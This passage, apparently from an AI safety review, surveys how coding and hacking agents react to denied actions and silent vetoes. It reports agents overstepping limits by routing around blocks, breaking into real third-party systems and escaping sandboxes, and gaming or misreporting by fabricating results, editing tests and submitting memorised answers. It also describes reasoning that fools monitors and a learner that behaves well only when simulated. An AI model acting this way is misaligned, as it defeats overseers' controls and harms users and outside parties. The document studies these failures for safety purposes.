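Most systems that block an agent's action also notify the agent, so there is far more evidence on visible denials than on silent ones. Some systems return only an error code, while others return an explanation and instructions for what to do next. An error code shows that something failed but not that a policy exists, so an agent that gets only the code is in much the same position as one whose action was silently vetoed.

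### Errors without an explanation

*Permission Denied* studied this question in August 2026 by running 12 coding agents on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each agent was a model paired with the software that operates it, and it tried every task three times at each of three levels of restriction. At the open level, the agent had administrator rights and full internet access. At the middle level, it ran as an ordinary user. At the strictest level, it was also limited to a fixed list of 205 internet domains and could write only to a few folders.

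Nobody told the agents about these limits. The operating system enforced them, so an agent that tried to cross one got an ordinary error, such as "read-only file system" or the web code 403, which means a server refused the request.

Under the strictest policy, success rates fell for all 12 agents, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its costs rose the most. The largest drop in success rate was Claude Sonnet 5's, though its costs rose by only 21.4%.

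Some of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks required something the policy forbade. The table shows how runs ended on the other 82.

| Level of restriction | Success | Ran out of time | Wrong solution | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary user | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Nearly all the extra failures were timeouts or wrong solutions, and early stops hardly increased. Some agents may still have given up, because a failed run counted as an early stop only if it was among the shortest tenth of runs on its task. A run in which the agent tried for most of the allotted time, then stopped and explained the problem to the user, would count as a wrong solution.

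Under the strictest policy, 675 of the 2,051 trials with complete records hit at least one block. Trials that hit the network block did so 10.5 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for blocks on administrator rights and exactly once for blocks on writing files. About 62% of the network denials were repeat attempts to reach an address that the policy had already blocked in the same trial. The agents may not have chosen all of these attempts, since package installers retry failed downloads automatically. Errors that look final, such as "read-only file system", led to no repeat attempts.

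Many agents looked for another way to do the task. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, 100 times each with no restrictions and 100 times each under the strictest policy, then read all 200 restricted runs. Under the strictest policy, the median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. Success held at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. The researchers attribute 97% of the cost increase to the agent building workarounds, such as compiling a set of tools from source code or finding substitute data. A few runs stopped soon after the block and cost very little.

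These workarounds mostly didn't defeat the policy. In one task, the agents needed a statistics package, and the main archive for it refused them in 31 of 36 trials. They tried other archives until they found an approved one that carried the package. Because the operating system enforced every limit, the experiment can't show whether the agents would have respected a limit they could break.

Agents persisted less honestly on one task, which required them to give the number of tokens in a dataset. The policy blocked the only site that could supply this number. In 13 trials the agent submitted the exact expected number anyway and passed, whereas it would have failed if it had reported the block instead. The record of one of these trials contains no successful download and no counting, so the model may have memorised the answer.

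### A refusal or a fault?

Agents are much less likely to work around a block when the message says that someone blocked the action on purpose, though some still do. Without other prompting, all nine models tested by Lian and colleagues achieved the blocked result less often after a policy denial (3% to 30% of runs) than after a technical fault (17% to 67%). As described earlier, the same models treated a failure with no stated reason much like a fault.

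In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found a similar effect in a coding agent. In each of six tasks, the agent had to fetch data from a service, write a file of results and check the file with tests. In one condition, the service refused access. The researchers ran the agent on two Qwen models, with and without a note saying that retrying or changing the request wouldn't help and that the agent should tell the user.

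In all 12 runs with the note, the agent reported the problem after a single request to the service and never wrote a results file. Without the note, the agent using the smaller model made 7.7 requests on average, reported the problem in 67% of runs, and wrote a results file in 33%. The agent using the larger model made 3.8 requests on average without the note, reported the problem in 50% of runs, and wrote a results file in 50%. The agent never had the data, so it must have made up the results in those files.

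The experiment used only six tasks per model, and the note told the agent what to do as well as what had happened. The results therefore show that agents follow such advice, but not whether the explanation alone would have been enough. The study by Lian and colleagues is better evidence on that, because its denials stated the policy without telling the agent to stop.

Agents sometimes stop at an obstacle even when nobody tells them to. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five models on messages from tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Agents that were told only that a permission was missing or that they had reached a usage limit ended their turn without fixing the problem in at least 89% of trials. When the message named the login tool, agents recovered from the missing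 permission 53% of the time, compared with 28% for the vaguer "Please re-authorize to continue."

The command-line agents in *Permission Denied* kept going much longer after a bare error. Their tasks probably offered more alternatives. A programmer who can't download a tool can often build it, but an agent that lacks a permission may have only one way to get it. The server agent is more like the programmer, because it has many ways to free disk space and to get rid of the archive.

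### What coding products tell the agent

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor sell coding agents that can use an automatic reviewer in place of most requests for human approval. When the reviewer blocks an action, each product returns an explanation to the agent.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that when the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands over to a person, or ends the process if no one is available. Anthropic tells the reviewer to judge an action by its real-world impact and not just by the text of the command, so the reviewer should have a better chance of catching a different command with the same effect as the blocked one.

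OpenAI's Codex distinguishes a denial from an error. According to its documentation, *Auto-review*, a denied agent gets the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by indirect means. It may continue only with a substantially safer alternative; otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. If the review times out, Codex tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the turn. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the reviewer checks that retry too.

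*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that within OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable way to continue after more than half of denials. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

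Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. They say that in most cases the agent can use the explanation for a block to continue in a safer or narrower way.

The developers reported all of these figures themselves, and none of them measures how often the agent respected the purpose of the block. A log can show a blocked command followed by an allowed one both when the agent recovered well and when it worked around the block. The reviewer may have allowed the second command because it was safer, or because it failed to recognise the command as a workaround. The latter is a real possibility, since Anthropic found that its reviewer missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions.

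If the reviewer blocks a harmless command by mistake, the agent does no damage by reaching the same result another way. Anthropic counts it as an advantage that the agent usually needs only one retry after such a false alarm. To measure how well agents respect denials, researchers would have to separate the justified denials from the mistaken ones and check the effect of what the agent did next.

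Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the main agent is under pressure to treat a boundary as one more obstacle, because it is optimised to complete the user's task. OpenAI therefore has a separate agent decide whether to allow an action, and monitors for attempts to game this reviewer.

### A failed upload

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company that shows why the reason for a block matters. After Claude tried and failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked that attempt, and the system asked the user what to do next.

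The first failure was an ordinary fault, so it was sensible to try putting the file somewhere else. The alternative still served the goal of sharing the report but ignored the unwritten expectation that the report should stay inside the company. Riskier substitutes like this are common enough that several studies examine them separately. Anthropic says only that in this incident and two others, Claude either found a safer path or checked with the user before going on. In this incident, the system itself prompted the user, so it is better evidence for the safeguard than for the agent's judgement.

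If the monitor had silently discarded the attempt to publish, the failed upload and the request to share the report would still be in the context. The model would have no new reason to keep the report private, so it might well choose another public site when resampled. A message saying that the report is confidential would give it a reason to avoid all public sites.

### When agents stop and report

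In some experiments, agents stop at a refusal almost every time. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested three coding agents with their usual permission prompts switched off: Claude Code, Codex, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Their job depended on a web address that refused their requests with a 403 error. The documentation listed an older address that would have let them finish the job, but with an instruction not to use it.

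Dhuri tested whether a file of rules would change the agents' behaviour. The agents stopped and reported the refusal in 15 of 15 runs with no file, 15 of 15 with the rules, and 14 of 15 with a file of neutral text. In a second set of tasks, the agents could get past an expired login with a destructive administrator command. They asked a person for confirmation in 11 of 15 runs with no file, 8 of 15 with the rules, and 9 of 15 with the neutral text. With so few runs, these differences are weak evidence that the files had any effect.

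In 90 of the runs, a filter blocked access to the forbidden addresses. Agents tried to get through in only five of those runs, and OpenCode was the agent in all five. In one, it sent seven requests to the destructive address, trying more than one login token. After those attempts, it frankly told the user that a filter had blocked it and that the rules also required a second person's approval. In at least one run that counts as "stopped and reported", the agent had also tried the forbidden address first.

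The marked address probably helps explain why these agents stopped when those in *Permission Denied* carried on. A reader of the documentation could see that the owners had considered the obvious alternative and ruled it out. A reader who saw only a "403" could not have known that.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested notices that asked an agent to withdraw but did not enforce the request. An agent logged in to a server to check its free disk space and read a notice that the server didn't allow automated access. Between 55% and 100% of agents that received the notice withdrew, depending on the model. An open-weights Llama model largely failed to engage with the notice. In a small earlier test, GPT-4o always withdrew by default, but went ahead in four of five runs when it was told in its instructions that the owner had authorised the check.

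Munirathinam then tried to stop agents that had already started work. Two OpenAI models received a notice to halt after their first or second command, but they finished the task in all 40 runs. When the notice came at the end of a command's output, the agents never mentioned it in 20 runs. When it came as a separate message, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but carried on. On the same task, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. In a related test with six models, software that ended the run as soon as the notice appeared worked in all 120 trials.

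The models in this study are well behind the current frontier, and a halt notice is much easier to overlook than a veto. The notice arrived with the output of a command that had worked, so the agent still had what it needed to continue, whereas a veto withholds the result. Even so, the study suggests that an agent in the middle of a task may read tool output mainly for the data it wants, and may not follow an instruction even when it notices it.

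### Where the message appears

The position of a message can matter as much as its wording. Woo and colleagues presented the same failures in different forms to 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the failure, the right response was to repeat the call, correct a value, or stop and tell the user.

One version deleted the failed call and its result from the context and added a note to the end of the user's earlier request. The note described the failure and what to do. For errors that the agent couldn't fix, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped 95% of the time when the researchers left the conversation unchanged, but only 2% of the time in this version. It always stopped when they kept the failed exchange and put the note in a new message after it.

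The agents seem to have carried on mostly because of where the note stood, rather than because the failure was erased. In another version, the researchers deleted the exchange and put the note in a new message, and average accuracy across the models was within four percentage points of the version that kept everything. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B never stopped in 60 cases under the first version, even when the note said "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 when the note came in a new message after the failed exchange. Apart from these two Llama models, the first version and the one that kept the exchange gave almost the same results on average.

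Records from real coding sessions test deletion more cleanly, because the note was in a new message whether or not the failed exchange was kept. Qwen3.6-27B chose the right next action in 57.8% of cases with the failed exchange and 45.6% without it. For a related model, the figures were 55.6% and 51.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the cases come from 30 points in six sessions, and the larger difference shrinks to about seven percentage points under stricter scoring. These results are weak evidence that keeping the record of a failure helps.

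A silent veto removes more than any of these versions because it also deletes the note. Woo and colleagues cite the closest result, which comes from earlier work on very small models. Those models repeated a failed call most often when they retried from a context with no trace of the first attempt. Agents under silent vetoes should show the same tendency.

### Explanations that the agent can't use

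Even a specific explanation doesn't help much if the agent isn't capable of acting on it. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. A second copy of the model checked each proposed action and returned a written critique if it rejected one. The agent could then revise the action, making up to three attempts per turn. After a third rejection, the system ran the last proposal anyway.

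In one successful case, the agent tried to change a flight without checking who the customer was. After receiving a critique that it had to verify the customer's identity first, the agent apologised, asked for either a passport number or an email address and postcode, and completed the change properly.

But Sah and colleagues report that after nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and either went in circles or stalled. This happened even though the agent usually got an action accepted on its next try (over 95% of the runs of consecutive rejections contained just one). In the 28 episodes where the agent used up all three attempts, each rejection came with the same reason, and only one of those episodes ended in success. Giving the checker the company's explicit rules reduced mistaken rejections but didn't improve recovery. The arrangement multiplied token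 use by 2.0 to 2.8.

These numbers are weaker evidence about the effect of rejections than they seem, because the models were poor at the tasks to begin with. The models succeeded in 21.3% of episodes with no rejections or errors and in 18.7% of episodes with a rejection but no other error, so the rejection itself may have had very little effect. Success was much lower, at 7.7%, when a rejection and a tool error occurred in the same episode. Current frontier models would probably make better use of a critique, judging by the coding products' figures, though those companies didn't run the same test.

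An explanation can also be wrong. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, some messages told the agent to run a terminal command that didn't fix the problem. When another model cut these messages down to the cause of the failure, recovery rose by an average of 37.5 percentage points. Cutting a correct suggestion made almost no difference. Woo and colleagues also warn that a system that mistakes a permanent refusal for a temporary fault may encourage the agent to keep trying.

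### What a silent veto leaves out

*AC4A* (2026), a proposed access-control system for agents, is based on the principle that an agent must know about a denial to respond to it appropriately. The agent might, for example, ask the user for permission or suggest a way to do the job without the protected resource, but it can't respond in these ways to a veto it isn't told about.

A visible failure may also help the agent later in the same task. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 56.8% of later errors of all types. Part of this gap may exist because some types of error are always easy to fix. But if agents do learn from failures they can see, a silent veto prevents that learning.

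Hiding a block from the agent and the user can also hurt the user. Codex shows users when it denies an action, so they can overrule a mistaken denial. If a monitor silently rejects a harmless action, the agent may take a worse one instead, and nobody will know there was a denial to overrule unless the operator reads the monitor's log.

Silence also helps the operator in one way. An unexplained error often prompts an agent to look for another route, but a silently vetoed agent meets no obstacle and so has no particular reason to search. The rate at which agents get around technical faults is therefore a poor estimate of how often they would get around a silent veto, and may well be too high.

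Even when the agent isn't told about vetoes, the host can count them and alert a person after three in a row, as Claude Code does with visible vetoes. If the server agent has a 50% chance of proposing the deletion on each draw, three vetoes in a row will happen 12.5% of the time, compared with 97% of the time if the chance is 99%. A run of vetoes is therefore a fairly good sign that the agent is committed to the action, and a sensible point to stop redrawing.

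The agent can't recover the reason for the veto by any of these means, and the reason seems to change its behaviour most. On the server, an agent told "command failed" could assume a fault and try to remove the archive with a different tool. "Denied by policy" would suggest that it shouldn't delete the archive at all. "Other teams still use this archive" would also be a reason not to set the retention period to zero, and would give the agent something useful to tell the user. After a silent veto, the agent has none of these messages, and the archive still looks like 300 gigabytes that it could clear.

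## Does closing the honest route lead agents to game the task?

A veto can remove the only permitted way to finish a task. If the shared archive is the only thing on the server big enough to free 200 gigabytes, an agent that can't delete it must either leave the task unfinished or do something it shouldn't. It might resort to specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a test, rule or reward while defeating its purpose.

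For example, suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function that checks whether a number is prime, but one of the tests wrongly requires the answer "not prime" for 7. The agent can report the mistake, or it can add a line that gives the wrong answer for 7 only. All the tests then pass, but the function is broken. The equivalent on the server would be to alter the report of free disk space without freeing any.

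An agent can respond to a blocked action with a workaround, which defeats the purpose of the veto, or by gaming the task, which defeats the purpose of the user's request. Researchers have tested for both by giving models with fixed weights a task whose permitted route is missing or keeps failing. What a model learns from penalties during training is a separate question. The agents in these tests can usually see that something is wrong, so the results are better evidence about why agents persist than about what they do after a silent veto.

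### Tests that no honest answer can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took 349 real software bugs from SWE-bench and 103 programming puzzles from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, and had a model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. One version of each task changes a single expected value, so that, for example, a test requiring f(2) to equal 4 now requires 5. The other version includes both requirements, which no ordinary function can meet. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed, so any pass counts as cheating.

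GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software bugs with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, where o3 cheated on 49% and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%. The average across eight models was 38%. More capable models generally cheated more, although Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. The agents cheated much less on the puzzles, and GPT-5 did so on only 2.9% of those with one wrong value. Difficulty doesn't seem to have driven the cheating, because agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy bugs than on those of hard ones.

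The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated on the puzzles. When the prompt only told GPT-5 to implement the specification, pass all the tests and not modify them, it cheated on 92% of the puzzles with contradictory tests. With the strict wording, it cheated on 1%. The strict wording reduced o3's rate less, from above 85% to 33%. On the software bugs, GPT-5 still cheated on 54% and Opus 4.1 on 50% with the strict wording, compared with 66% and 55% with looser instructions.

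Zhong and colleagues also tried making the test files read-only, which is similar to blocking one kind of action. This worked well on Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing the tests, but models could still cheat in other ways. Hiding the tests entirely brought cheating close to zero, but the agents solved fewer of the original tasks, which were possible to solve.

### When the safe tool keeps failing

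*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents two tools that could complete the same task, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and explained the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, with a note that the fault was in the software behind it and not in the agent's call. If the agent didn't use the harmful tool, it received increasingly urgent messages, for example about deadlines or scarce resources. The run ended when the agent used the harmful tool or the messages ran out.

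Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool in 79.0% of cases, the highest rate in the study, while o3 had the lowest rate. The tool's name strongly affected some models. Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the description and warnings were the same. An agent that avoids an action mainly because of its label may still choose a harmful substitute with an innocent name, such as a change to a retention period.

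These rates don't show how much the closed route contributed, because the safe tool failed in every scenario. To measure that, researchers would need to run the same scenarios with a safe tool that works.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (March 2026) gave two older open models the same bank transfer requests, with and without a tool for making transfers. With the tool, Llama 3.1 broke the transfer rules in up to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. Without it, the model refused, but it couldn't have made a forbidden transfer anyway. The comparison therefore can't show that access to the tool made the model less willing to follow the rules.

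Agents can also cross a boundary after an ordinary fault, such as a rate limit. Lian and colleagues summarise a November 2026 paper, *Recovery Gone Too Far*, in which agents responded to such faults by turning to a substitute tool. Whether the substitute was acceptable depended on the state of what it acted on. For example, overwriting a shared code repository is harmless if nobody else has added anything, but otherwise it can destroy a colleague's work. Agents crossed the boundary in 23% to 97% of the risky scenarios. The paper proposes a monitor that withholds the substitute call once, which presumably gives the agent a chance to reconsider.

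Much of the harm after a fault may come from clumsiness. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) estimates that agents went on to take a harmful step in 24.6% of episodes where an action had partly gone through before something failed. Of the 30 harmful cases in the sample, 20 were duplicates, such as an order placed twice, and only four were destructive. The paper doesn't claim that the fault was the only cause, since an agent can make a bad plan even without a fault.

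### Hacking exercises that reached real companies

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available.

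In two of the cases, the intended route had clearly closed. In the first, the evaluation system shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, decided that neighbouring systems on the network were part of the exercise, and broke into one of them. In the second, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its own target offline, recognised that it could no longer solve the task, and tried to abort, but the abort command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into a third party's machine and gained administrator access.

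Anthropic describes the behaviour as reckless pursuit of the assigned task and biased reasoning about whether the systems were real. It found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond solving the exercise. The company is judging its own models, and the evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate independently.

The bias was clearest in a run where Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs from that run one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly stated in its reasoning that the system was real for only 1% of its actions. An agent's explanation of why a step is acceptable may therefore be unreliable. It can also mislead a monitor that reads the reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos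 5's actions when it could see the reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't.

Anthropic also reran the models from the middle of their transcripts, with the evidence edited. Vague signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention the possibility, but didn't noticeably change what it did. A single line stating that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route in every rerun. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. When the research model saw only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it attacked none of the real targets but always looked for simulated ones.

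In those reruns, the models kept the goal and gave up the forbidden method, which is close to coherent adaptation. But Anthropic points out that a model that keeps searching may eventually mistake another real system for a simulated one.

Clear information also lost its effect quickly. When a user message reminding Mythos 5 of the permitted scope was the last thing in its context, the model stopped 90% of the time. This fell to 55% when the model had taken one more turn after the reminder, and to 40% after three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A silent veto gives the model no such reminder.

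In a few reruns, Anthropic used the reviewer from its coding product to block actions and give the agent the reason. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information. The research model rarely continued its attack after a block, but the reviewer would have blocked only 7% of its actions.

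Newer models did better in simulated versions of these situations. In a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In coding tasks that an agent couldn't finish without breaking out of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in 0%. The testing software was set up to actively provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. In the hacking exercise, the two newer models acted harmfully only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

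### Three reasons to persist

An agent that keeps going after its permitted route closes may be pursuing the assigned task too single-mindedly, may have a learned habit of trying something else whenever a call fails, or may have a goal of its own that the blocked action served. These explanations lead to different predictions about the server.

| Explanation | After a silent veto | If the disk also holds 200 gigabytes of obvious rubbish | If the agent sees an error instead |
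|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pursuit of the task | It returns to the archive for as long as that looks like the best way to free space | It clears the rubbish and leaves the archive alone | It keeps looking for a way to free space, much as before |
| Habit of recovering from errors | It carries on as usual, with no extra search for alternatives | It clears whatever it would have cleared anyway | It searches for alternatives much more |
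| A separate goal | It returns to the archive even when that doesn't help the user | It still goes after the archive | It keeps trying, and may hide what it is doing |

If the agent proposes the same deletion again after a silent veto, its behavior fits all three explanations. An observer learns more by changing the situation, for instance by adding the rubbish or letting the agent reach 200 gigabytes, and then checking whether it still tries to delete the archive.

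The incidents best support the explanation that the models were pursuing the task. The models dropped particular targets when the evidence was clear enough, but they kept trying to solve the exercise. A separate interest in attacking those companies would not explain why they started looking for simulated targets.

There is also good evidence for a recovery habit. Models treat unexplained failures like faults. When Lian and colleagues added one sentence of ordinary recovery advice to a policy denial, seven of nine models reached the forbidden result in 46% to 100% of runs, up from 3% to 30%. Developers write such advice to help agents recover from faults, but agents also follow it after a policy denial, when they shouldn't. The habit can also be fairly mechanical. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the type of fault, included at least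 three consecutive calls to the same tool.

But agents don't need to experience a failure before they take a forbidden route. In a test with real file-handling software, two of the models that Lian and colleagues studied put a restricted file in the forbidden folder by an unblocked route in 21 of 40 runs, without being denied first. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate only from 33% to 38%. Agents didn't need a failed submission to cheat, though even those with a single submission may have seen failures, because they could run the tests themselves. If the habit were the whole explanation, silently vetoed agents would rarely look for workarounds. These results suggest that some would still find one because it looks like a good way to do the task.

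These studies offer only weak evidence that the agents had a separate goal, but such a goal would be hard to detect. The models in Anthropic's incidents didn't conceal what they did, but this counts only slightly against a separate goal, because models that described their targets as part of the exercise had little reason to hide anything. Dishonesty isn't strong evidence for a separate goal either, because an agent may lie to make its assigned task look finished. When Woo and colleagues denied a coding agent its data, for example, it sometimes made up a results file.

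One reported case is harder to classify. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports that the maintainer of a software project rejected an autonomous agent's contribution because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about the maintainer and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. The post might have been a crude attempt to get the contribution accepted, in which case the agent was still pursuing its task, or it might have been an imitation of how people online respond to rejection. Rerunning the agent with the contribution already accepted elsewhere would help to distinguish these explanations.

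The third explanation is still worth considering because, in the earlier experiments on self-preservation, some agents did worse on a test when a high score would have led to their deletion. But for ordinary tasks like the one on the server, an agent pursuing its task too strongly, and to a lesser extent a recovery habit, is enough to explain the current evidence.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

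Many of these tests leave the agent no acceptable way to finish. In *PropensityBench*, an agent that behaves perfectly gets errors and impatient messages until the run ends. In the main *ImpossibleBench* experiments, the instructions told agents to stop if the tests were wrong, but the software kept them running for a fixed number of turns and showed them their failures. An agent might reasonably conclude that the user wants a passing result by any means, or that the situation is artificial. The high rates may therefore reflect the tests' design as well as the agent's tendencies.

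Experiments that give agents a way out partly support this objection. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run immediately by requesting human intervention. On the software bugs with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller, so the lack of an exit doesn't explain all the cheating. Performance on the original tasks, which were possible to solve, fell only slightly.

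In a similar test, Anthropic told its research model that it could use a command to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. In reruns from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it quit within four turns every time. In reruns from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The model may have been harder to stop once it had built up a case for continuing, which would fit the way scope reminders lost their effect.

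The option to stop also has to remain in the agent's context. In long tasks, the host may replace earlier text with a summary that omits a limit. In one scenario in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), the instructions restricted an agent to one organisation's resources and required it to report the task as blocked if the documented checks couldn't recover a missing file. The summary dropped this instruction, and the agent fetched a file from a source outside the limit.

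It is hard to tell how often agents run into such dead ends in ordinary use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* found that agents exceeded what the user had delegated in 261 of 695 reported failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorts failures differently, agents expanded the task without approval in 7.5% of cases and bypassed security controls in 1.3%. Both papers give shares of failures rather than of all tasks, so they can't confirm or refute the high rates in the stress tests.

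An operator who uses silent vetoes can still provide an exit, as long as it is in the instructions from the start. The exit could make a large difference even if the agent would rarely choose it on the first draw. In the earlier two-plan example, a silent veto led to the retention trick 80% of the time, because the agent initially had a 0.8% chance of using the trick and a 0.2% chance of stopping to ask. Suppose a clearly worded exit raises the chance of asking to 3% and lowers only the chance of the deletion. After the same veto, the agent would ask 79% of the time and use the trick 21% of the time.

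## What does a model learn if vetoed or penalised behaviour is used for training?

So far the agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have stayed fixed. An agent with fixed weights can't learn from a silent veto within a single run, because the veto leaves nothing in its context. But developers use records of what agents did to train the next version of the model. A veto can then change behaviour even though no model reads about it, and the direction of the change depends on how the training software handles the vetoed proposal.

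In reinforcement learning, a model takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training changes the model in ways that tend to increase that reward. The model's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The value of an action is the total reward expected after taking it, with later rewards usually counting slightly less than immediate ones.

### A decision process with a monitor in it

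Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that whatever action the policy picks is the action that happens. The standard model, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P_S(s′ | s, a) of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ after action *a*, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ below one. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop the assumption. Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds one more component:

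P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action *a* runs in state *s* when the learner's policy is π. Without a monitor, it is π(a | s).

Silent resampling fits this definition exactly. One of Langlois and Everitt's examples is a constraint that sets P_A to π(a | s)/Z for allowed actions and to zero for the rest, which is the same conditional distribution that resampling produces. P_A can also depend on the whole policy, so the definition covers a supervisor who inspects a network's activations before letting it proceed. It also covers a robot with a damaged arm.

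A learner that loses reward to a monitor might adapt in two ways. It could steer towards situations where the monitor interferes less, for example by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call the incentive to do this an adversarial state incentive. It could also change its policy so that the monitor allows its actions in the situation it is already in, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. In the server case, moving the archive to a machine that the monitor doesn't cover would illustrate the state incentive, and the retention trick would illustrate the policy incentive.

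### Some learners ignore the monitor

Whether either incentive arises depends on what the learning algorithm solves for.

| What the algorithm solves for | Example | Incentive to reach states with less interference | Incentive to get the current action past the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest total reward | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| The best value, assuming the best next action | Q-learning | No | No |
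| The value of its own policy, using the next action it would propose | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| The value of its own policy, using the next action that runs | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try many slightly different policies and move towards those that get more reward. They use no information about where the reward came from, so if getting round the monitor increases reward, training shifts the policy towards doing that.

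Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. The estimates settle when they satisfy the equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

P_A doesn't appear in this equation, so the monitor doesn't change the values that Q-learning converges to. It affects only which actions run, and therefore which estimates get updated. The learner ends up with the policy that would be best if there were no monitor, and keeps proposing actions that the monitor vetoes.

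Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of the next action in the sequence. With a monitor in place, that next action could be the one the policy would propose or the one that actually runs. If the software uses the proposed action, the update again ignores the monitor. If it uses the executed action, the values reflect future vetoes, but the agent still picks its current action as though nothing would stop it.

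The convergence proofs require every action to run repeatedly in every state, which is impossible if a monitor blocks every attempt at a vetoed action. The estimated value of deleting the archive would then stay at its starting guess, and the agent might keep proposing the deletion or drop it, depending on how high that guess was. The results also apply only to problems small enough to store a separate value for each state and action, conditions very different from those of a language model.

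### Behaving well in the simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the theory in a small environment where the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. One time in ten, the environment sends it to the one it didn't choose. Doing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor replaces the real action with an abort, which carries a penalty of 3.

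Each algorithm settled on a single policy across its 100 runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality and exploited the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept catching them. By the stated rewards, and ignoring the discount, that policy averages −2.6 per attempt. Empirical Sarsa took the abort into account and chose the simulation, where it could exploit the flaw without being stopped, for an average of 0.6. Evolution strategies found the highest-earning policy, which completes the task honestly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. It earns 2.7, compared with 1.8 for complete honesty.

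The most successful agent had therefore learned to look cooperative whenever the supervisor simulated it. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring Q-learning agent may be preferable because its constant failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

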